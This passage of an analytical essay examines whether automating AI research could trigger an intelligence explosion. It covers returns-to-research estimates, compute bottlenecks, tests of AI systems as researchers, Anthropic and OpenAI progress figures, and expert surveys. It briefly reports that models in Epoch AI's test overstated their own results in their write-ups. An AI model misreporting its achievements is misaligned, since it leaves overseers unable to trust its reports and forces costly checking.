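| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate is less certain than its range suggests, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time from another paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

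Counting authors is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, which came from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them. A new field also starts from a small base, so its specialists can grow in number much faster than the wider community whose ideas they use. The count then exaggerates the growth in effort, which makes the estimate of r too low. The count also exaggerates this growth if newcomers are less productive on average than the pioneers were, and understates it if better tools have made everyone more productive.

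### A software explosion on fixed computers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, uses these figures to examine what would happen if AI could do all the research at an AI company while the company's stock of computers stayed the same. It starts mainly from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and raises it to account for two kinds of progress that the estimate misses. Developers improve a system after its main training run, for instance with better prompts and tools, and more efficient training can make a system more capable as well as cheaper. Each might double r, which gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. Past researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments, so the paper lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose computing power is fixed.

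Forethought gives several reasons why fixed computing power might slow research without stopping it. A more efficient algorithm makes experiments cheaper, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could fix bugs before running experiments, abandon failing ones early and learn more from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

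Training runs, which can take months, might also get shorter. If efficiency improved thirtyfold, a company could finish training in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better system. Ord doubts that this shortening could continue indefinitely, but a great deal could happen before it stopped.

Forethought concludes that an explosion would be "at least decently likely". Software progress that eventually fizzled could still be fast at first. For example, if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

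Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated the process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They reached their central value for r in steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after the main training run | 4 |
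| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Each step is a judgement, and the final figure is only slightly above 1. Leaving out either of the two upward adjustments would bring it below 1, while leaving out the fifth step would raise it to about 2. To account for this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates.

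They also had to assume how much faster research would become at the moment of full automation. They imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour. Because the need to run experiments would limit the gains from that labour, they guessed that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Finally, they assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. They based this range on how much less computation a human brain seems to need to learn than AI does, and on a good deal of guesswork about how far AI could improve on the brain.

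In about 60 per cent of the simulations, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20 per cent it makes at least ten years' worth. A year's worth is a year of progress at the recent overall rate, half of which is attributed to software and half to growing computing power.

These results depend much less on runaway growth than they seem to. Three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress, so an initial sixfold jump in speed would fit it into one year, even if progress never accelerated again. About 60 per cent of the assumed range for this jump is above sixfold. Ten years of progress would need a twentyfold jump, and about 17 per cent of the range is above that. The headline figures would therefore be much the same if r were exactly 1. They are mainly estimates of a large one-off speed-up, which is important but is not the runaway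 growth that the singularity hypothesis predicts.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Forethought's simulations cut r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for having no extra computing power for experiments. AI companies' spending suggests a much bigger cut. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If most of the rest is computing power, a 1 per cent increase in labour alone raises research effort by only about a third of a per cent, which cuts r to about a third of its value.

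A cut of that size would bring most of the favourable estimates below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Dividing these by three gives values between 0.4 and 0.6. The same cut in Forethought's chain of adjustments would give a central value of about 0.5.

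Forethought replies that companies trained larger systems as they acquired more computing power, so the number of full-size experiments they could run hardly grew. If those are the experiments that matter, past progress didn't depend on running more of them, and estimates of returns based on that progress need little correction.

The threefold cut also assumes that a company can replace computing power with labour to a moderate degree. No cut is needed if it can do so easily, while even a very high r is not enough if it can hardly do so at all. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case would require using the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another.

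| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion on fixed computers requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (labour replaces computing power easily) | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above about 3, if labour is a third of research costs |
| Below 1 (labour is a poor replacement) | Ideas that get easier to find, so that even a fixed team of people would cause an explosion |

They consider the last requirement fairly implausible, so the elasticity could decide the whole question.

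One estimate of how easily computing power can replace research staff uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

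But although calculations became cheaper, experiments close to the size of the best current system became more expensive because those systems grew so quickly. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

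Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and the data are too poor to tell. The staff numbers include people who do no research. No company published a long record of its computing power for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research computing power and final training runs took 10 per cent.

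An error in the ratio matters little if the ratio stayed constant, but the second result could be badly distorted if it changed. That result is also hard to reconcile with the history of AI. A constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never grew. If thinking could not make up for this, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and there is little sign that it did. One possible explanation is that researchers got better at learning from small experiments, as Forethought expects AI researchers to do.

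### How much progress came from data and scale

The speed of software progress, which everything so far takes as known, is also uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, compares estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to train a system of given ability has fallen. Their ranges of uncertainty together span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

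Many earlier calculations assumed that efficiency improved threefold a year. Using tenfold instead would roughly double r, if research effort grew as fast as those calculations assumed. But Ho doubts that new algorithms can account for so much progress. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, even though the two systems have fairly similar designs.

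Part of the explanation may be that some algorithms help more as computing power grows. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. Extending the trend to the size of recent large systems gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from two innovations. If so, what looked like steady research progress came from a couple of ideas combined with growing computing power, and this source of progress would disappear if computing power stopped growing.

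The largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the systems in question, so the extrapolation is enormous. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because those were the computers they had. Researchers with a fixed supply of computing power would have a reason to look for different algorithms, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

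Better training data may explain even more. Developers once trained language models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now select the text carefully and use AI to write some of it. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. A technique called distillation, in which a small system learns from the output of a larger one, can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation.

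If spending on data produced much of the progress, then dividing progress by the number of researchers gives them too much credit and overestimates r. Distillation is especially misleading because it makes existing abilities cheaper to reproduce but doesn't let a company build a system better than any it has already trained. However, AI might learn to create better training data itself, which could keep the feedback loop going without larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text is probably a one-off gain, but that AI may be able to automate the design of tasks for later stages of training.

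In the Epoch AI essay, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before, because he expects the need for computing power to be a serious bottleneck. He still sees about a 15 per cent chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year of automating research.

### How strong the loop is now

The returns ratio r describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research. Until then, the tasks that only people can do may limit overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: the same computers can do more AI research, and a smaller share of tasks still needs a person. Running more copies of a system does little to reduce the delay from the remaining human tasks, so greater capability matters in a way that simple estimates of r do not capture. The model covers only AI replacing human thinking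 and leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without growth in staff or computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress directly, by changing how hard the next improvement is to find, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that helps with the research. The strength of each of these two loops is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

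Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises yearly progress by 0.5 per cent through the direct loop. Suppose it also makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to progress, so the second loop adds 0.6 per cent. Together the loops add 1.1 per cent, which is more than the initial 1 per cent improvement, so progress accelerates, though neither loop could have caused this alone.

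One estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r, the returns to research effort, equal to 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the score. For the feedback loop to sustain an acceleration, each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

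Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

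Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain is only about 4 per cent a point. Research also depends on more than labour, so even a correct figure for staff would overstate the effect on research as a whole.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while effort only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent observed. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The loop has more likely than not been too weak until now, but the margin is smaller than the errors in the inputs.

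The 9 per cent is also an average over a period when AI's usefulness was rising. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. The calculation also leaves out the extra computers that companies buy as their revenue grows, which could sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not.

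### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI could improve algorithms at an accelerating rate without getting much better at other work. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that help find better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. The wider economy depends on broad capabilities, including the ability to handle messy problems where nobody can quickly check the answer.

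They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A computer can measure at once whether a change makes a program run faster, so AI can try thousands of changes and keep the best. There is no such test for judging which line of research will matter in five years. A narrow acceleration might therefore bring breakthroughs in mathematics, software and computational chemistry while much other work changed slowly.

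The acceleration inside AI laboratories might also end early, because some of the things that are easiest to improve can only be improved a little. If a piece of code already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. But narrow progress could become broad if, for example, an AI system trying to raise its test scores discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples. The singularity hypothesis depends on something like this, because it predicts a transformation of the world as well as faster progress inside laboratories.

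### The missing measurements

AI companies have much of the information that outside researchers lack. There is no public data on how much they spend on running AI for their own research. Estimates of the computing power used to train new models have been unreliable since 2024, so outsiders cannot measure recent progress in algorithms well. Researchers could calculate r for the companies themselves, without relying on counts of published papers, if they had records of the companies' spending on staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and of the share of technical advances that AI produced.

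An experiment would narrow the dispute about computing power more than any other measurement, because an r of 1.5 leads to an explosion if labour can easily replace computing power and to a fizzle if it can't. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit that such a trial would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of some of the staff, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the computing power or twice both.

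A separate trial could randomly assign successive AI models to researchers and measure how much more they get done with each. This would replace the 9 per cent figure, which relies on self-reported productivity, with a direct measurement. Companies would have to repeat the trial with every new generation of models, since the figure seems to be rising.

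## Tests of AI systems as AI researchers, and records from AI companies

Until AI companies run trials of that sort, the most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from outsiders' tests of AI models on research problems and from figures the companies publish about themselves. The tests suggest that the models of 2026 were strong at research engineering but poor at producing new ideas. The company figures show that progress sped up at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not why.

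### Reinventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether AI models could match a discovery people had just made, an improved method for training AI systems. The models had not seen this method, and they ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments trying to invent one that worked as well. Epoch AI scored them by how much of the human method's gain they achieved.

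OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Even if the models' ideas were good, people would have to check every claim because of this, and the checking could become a bottleneck.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Tests like this soon go out of date, because testers need a new discovery once models have learned the answer in training.

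The study covers a single discovery, and another might have produced quite different scores. The comparison is also harsher than it looks, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked. Human researchers try many ideas that fail, so an average researcher with the same budget might also have scored well below 100 per cent. The low scores still matter because the feedback loop depends on someone finding the ideas that work.

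### Open-ended questions

Most tests of research ability use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that these tests miss much of what AI researchers do. To address this, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agents' work. The team preferred this to anonymous peer review, which they consider overstretched and erratic.

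They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the researchers recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome afterwards.

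Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have worked on a question for months may undervalue an answer unlike their own. But the test was also easier for the agents in one way, because they were given a question that the authors already knew could lead to a paper.

In November 2026, METR tested public models on a wider range of work and found a similar pattern (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and had earlier found that the length of task the best models can complete was doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered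 none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even the results on checkable tasks may exaggerate how useful AI is inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI reported and 41 times what Google reported. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, but some of it may come from the projections, which convert scores on one index into task lengths on another.

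### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

The amount of code is a poor measure of research because faster coding does not shorten experiments. When code is easier to write, people also write it for less important purposes.

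Anthropic tried to measure something closer to research in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. These ratings may overstate Claude's contribution, since the models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their own achievements.

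Taken at face value, the 26 per cent figure implies that research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if Claude finished its share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

The result depends heavily on what the company counts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said humans made less than 10% of directional decisions. That is hard to reconcile with people still leading about three-quarters of the research two months later. Anthropic also stressed in June that full recursive self-improvement, with an AI designing its own successor, had not happened. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly loose instructions, which is a limited example of one model building another. According to the forecasting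 company FutureSearch, Google's published description of Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The speed at which models improve is better evidence than whether people or AI wrote the code. METR studied this speed at Anthropic using the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't properly check its reasoning because the public report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative (O'Shei, 2026, *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*).

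Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI had made them twelve times as productive. If that estimate were right and nothing else had changed, a 1.9-fold speed-up in progress would mean that a 1 per cent increase in research labour raised the rate of progress by only about a quarter of a per cent. This is close to the one-third implied by researchers' share of costs, and is what one would expect if experiments were holding the work back. But staff may have overestimated how much AI helped them, in which case the calculation understates how much labour contributes.

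In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. The blogger notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have adopted the same technique later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

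This explanation fits work by Epoch AI, which tested several curves, including a hyperbola, by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of its four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, but at a steady rate. That looks like a spurt caused by a new technique, though a few years of data are too little to rule out a slight upward curve.

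### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different record in November 2026. Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave it a 50 per cent chance and 1.39 if it gave it 25 per cent. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens, and a lower value is better.

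OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that modern AI systems mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He therefore wants companies to compare their models' loss and use it in shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed his figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

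Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each equal reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

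### Why the loss fell faster

More computing power may explain much of the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that solving this in early 2026 let the company apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it previously couldn't exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from that time, codenamed Spud, as the combined result of two years of research.

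The rest of the record supports gw's account. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the rapid fall in loss in 2026 therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with GPT-4.5 by making the model larger.

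Better methods and data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The training runs were small and the tests fairly easy, so the balance may differ for the largest models. But if a company obtained much better data, its models' loss could fall sharply without any help from AI systems doing research.

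Of the possible explanations for the break, AI labour matters most for the singularity hypothesis, but it probably came too late to be the cause. Developers have to do most of the research for a model before its training ends. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1 per cent of research at Anthropic, and the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for AI coding was only beginning to grow, rising a hundredfold over the next six months. AI labour could have kept the loss falling later in the year. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

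The break could also be partly a measurement error. The sample of code is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so an uncorrected curve would hide some early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration.

### What loss leaves out

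Even an accurate loss curve leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress happens this way among models anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent.

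A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Two general capability indexes, one of them Epoch AI's, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesises that differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers may explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

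Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks to using it as a limit. The two companies measure loss on different data, so readers can compare only the shapes of their curves.

### A paper that found no acceleration

A year earlier, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record did not support an intelligence explosion. He presented a curve of falling loss from 2012 to 2025 with no break in it, and concluded that AI progress still depended entirely on people adding resources.

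But he calculated the losses on his curve, rather than measuring them, by applying a scaling law published in 2020 to the growth in computing power used for training. This calculation leaves out better methods and AI labour, so the curve couldn't show an acceleration caused by either, and would have been smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself. His curve is therefore not evidence that loss was falling slowly up to 2025, although OpenAI's measurements do support him on that.

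El Louadi also notes that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The rise in spending is real, but MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. His strongest point is that people conceived every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. The low scores in Epoch AI's test suggest that this had not changed much by late 2026.

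### The wider economy

National statistics show little effect from AI so far. Jason Furman, an economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI rather than from work done by AI. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

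These figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence about the feedback loop inside AI companies. These companies' researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so their work could go twice as fast without changing national productivity. If research at AI companies accelerated for several years and productivity elsewhere hardly moved, that would be better evidence that the gains were narrow.

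### Telling a spurt from sustained acceleration

A brief speedup and the start of a sustained acceleration look the same at first, but they should later differ in ways that companies and outside testers could observe.

| What to observe | After a passing spurt | In a sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| A company's trend after its first break | Stays straight or flattens | Keeps getting steeper |
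| Loss compared with the computing power used in training | Returns to a steady relationship | Falls further below the old relationship with each model |
| Progress after allowing for extra staff and computing power | Returns to its earlier pace | Keeps speeding up |
| AI scores on newly discovered human training methods | Stay low | Rise with each generation |

Comparing loss with computing power would be the easiest of these checks, and Raschka has asked OpenAI to publish that comparison. If the 2026 models used much more computing power, gw's explanation is probably right. If they did not, better methods must account for the improvement, and OpenAI would need to show how many of those methods came from AI.

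The most important check is to allow for extra staff and computing power, because AI companies keep adding computing power and the raw trend combines its effect with that of the feedback loop. A better measure is the rate of decline in the computation needed to reach a fixed loss. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If that yearly figure rose to 5-fold and then 10-fold while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, a one-off backlog of research would be a poor explanation.

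Even good data will take time to collect. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If each cycle of the feedback loop takes that long, only one or two have finished since the break, and four more would take about two years.

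## Expert surveys and the record of dated predictions

Because there are so few measurements of the feedback loop, many people rely on what experts expect. Most surveys ask when AI will match people, which reveals little about what would happen afterwards. The few that ask about an intelligence explosion mainly ask whether progress would accelerate. They barely cover whether it would run away, and they don't ask whether it would lead to a single end state.

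### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers the same question about an intelligence explosion in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, the largest. The team emailed people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered $50 for a reply and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on the future of AI would not be especially likely to answer. Of the 18,459 people it reached, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

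Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 299 saw this one. It presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Respondents judged how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) is the source of the 2016 figures.

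| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents, 2016 | Share of respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

The median answer was an "about even chance" in both years, and AI Impacts reports the same for 2022. The median alone makes the researchers seem to agree more than they did. Only about a fifth of them chose that answer, and it was the median because responses were spread almost evenly over the five options.

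AI Impacts also asked other respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within thirty years. A third group gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. These answers are reasonably consistent, but a sceptic can quote the two-year figure of 20 per cent and a supporter the thirty-year figure of 80 per cent from the same survey.

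The answers about an explosion hardly changed in seven years. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the researchers' combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, yet their median answers about an explosion stayed the same. This could be reasonable, because the questions about an explosion assume such machines already exist. It also suggests that respondents were judging an argument they already knew rather than drawing on new evidence about the feedback loop.

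Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held progress back the most, and that halving researchers' effort would have been among the least harmful changes. If they were right, extra research labour adds less to progress than the more optimistic estimates assume, which bears on whether AI researchers could cause an intelligence explosion without more computing power. But so many people answered 0 or 100 per cent that the team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

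### How far the wording moves the answer

The same survey shows how much wording can matter. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task, but not until 2116 when it was about machines doing every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Some people gave the year by which they expected an even chance of machines doing every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk to human existence from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

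*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also used an inconsistent definition. It described an explosion to interviewees as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", but growth that gets faster each time is more than exponential. An interviewee who expected a steady doubling time and one who expected a finite-time singularity could both have agreed with that description.

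### Newer surveys

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to make the question more exact by asking how likely AI was to advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured the advance by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer systems. The median answer was 20 per cent among eight specialists in forecasting AI and 8 per cent among ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

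They then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the specialists' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. The specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not only under a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Eighteen people are too few to represent a profession, and a threefold acceleration could be a one-off spurt. Still, the exercise is useful because it identifies an observation that would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

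Field and colleagues asked researchers for their reasoning instead of probabilities. They invited 182 and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, many of whom they had found through recommendations or by searching for work on self-improving AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 doubted explosive growth because of technical constraints. Interviewees mentioned computing power as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder for AI, which fits the later tests of AI systems as researchers.

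Economists expect much less disruption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave an average 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all factory work. Even in that scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist expected American output to grow by 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, and the median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent. At those rates the economy would double every 20 and 13 years respectively, compared with every few weeks in Hanson's next growth mode.

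The economists pointed to slow adoption, the time it takes to build power stations, and the fact that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth. The first two reasons are specific and could be right. The third is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't help much with a hypothesis about something that has never happened. The scenario also doesn't mention AI improving AI, so the economists may not have considered it.

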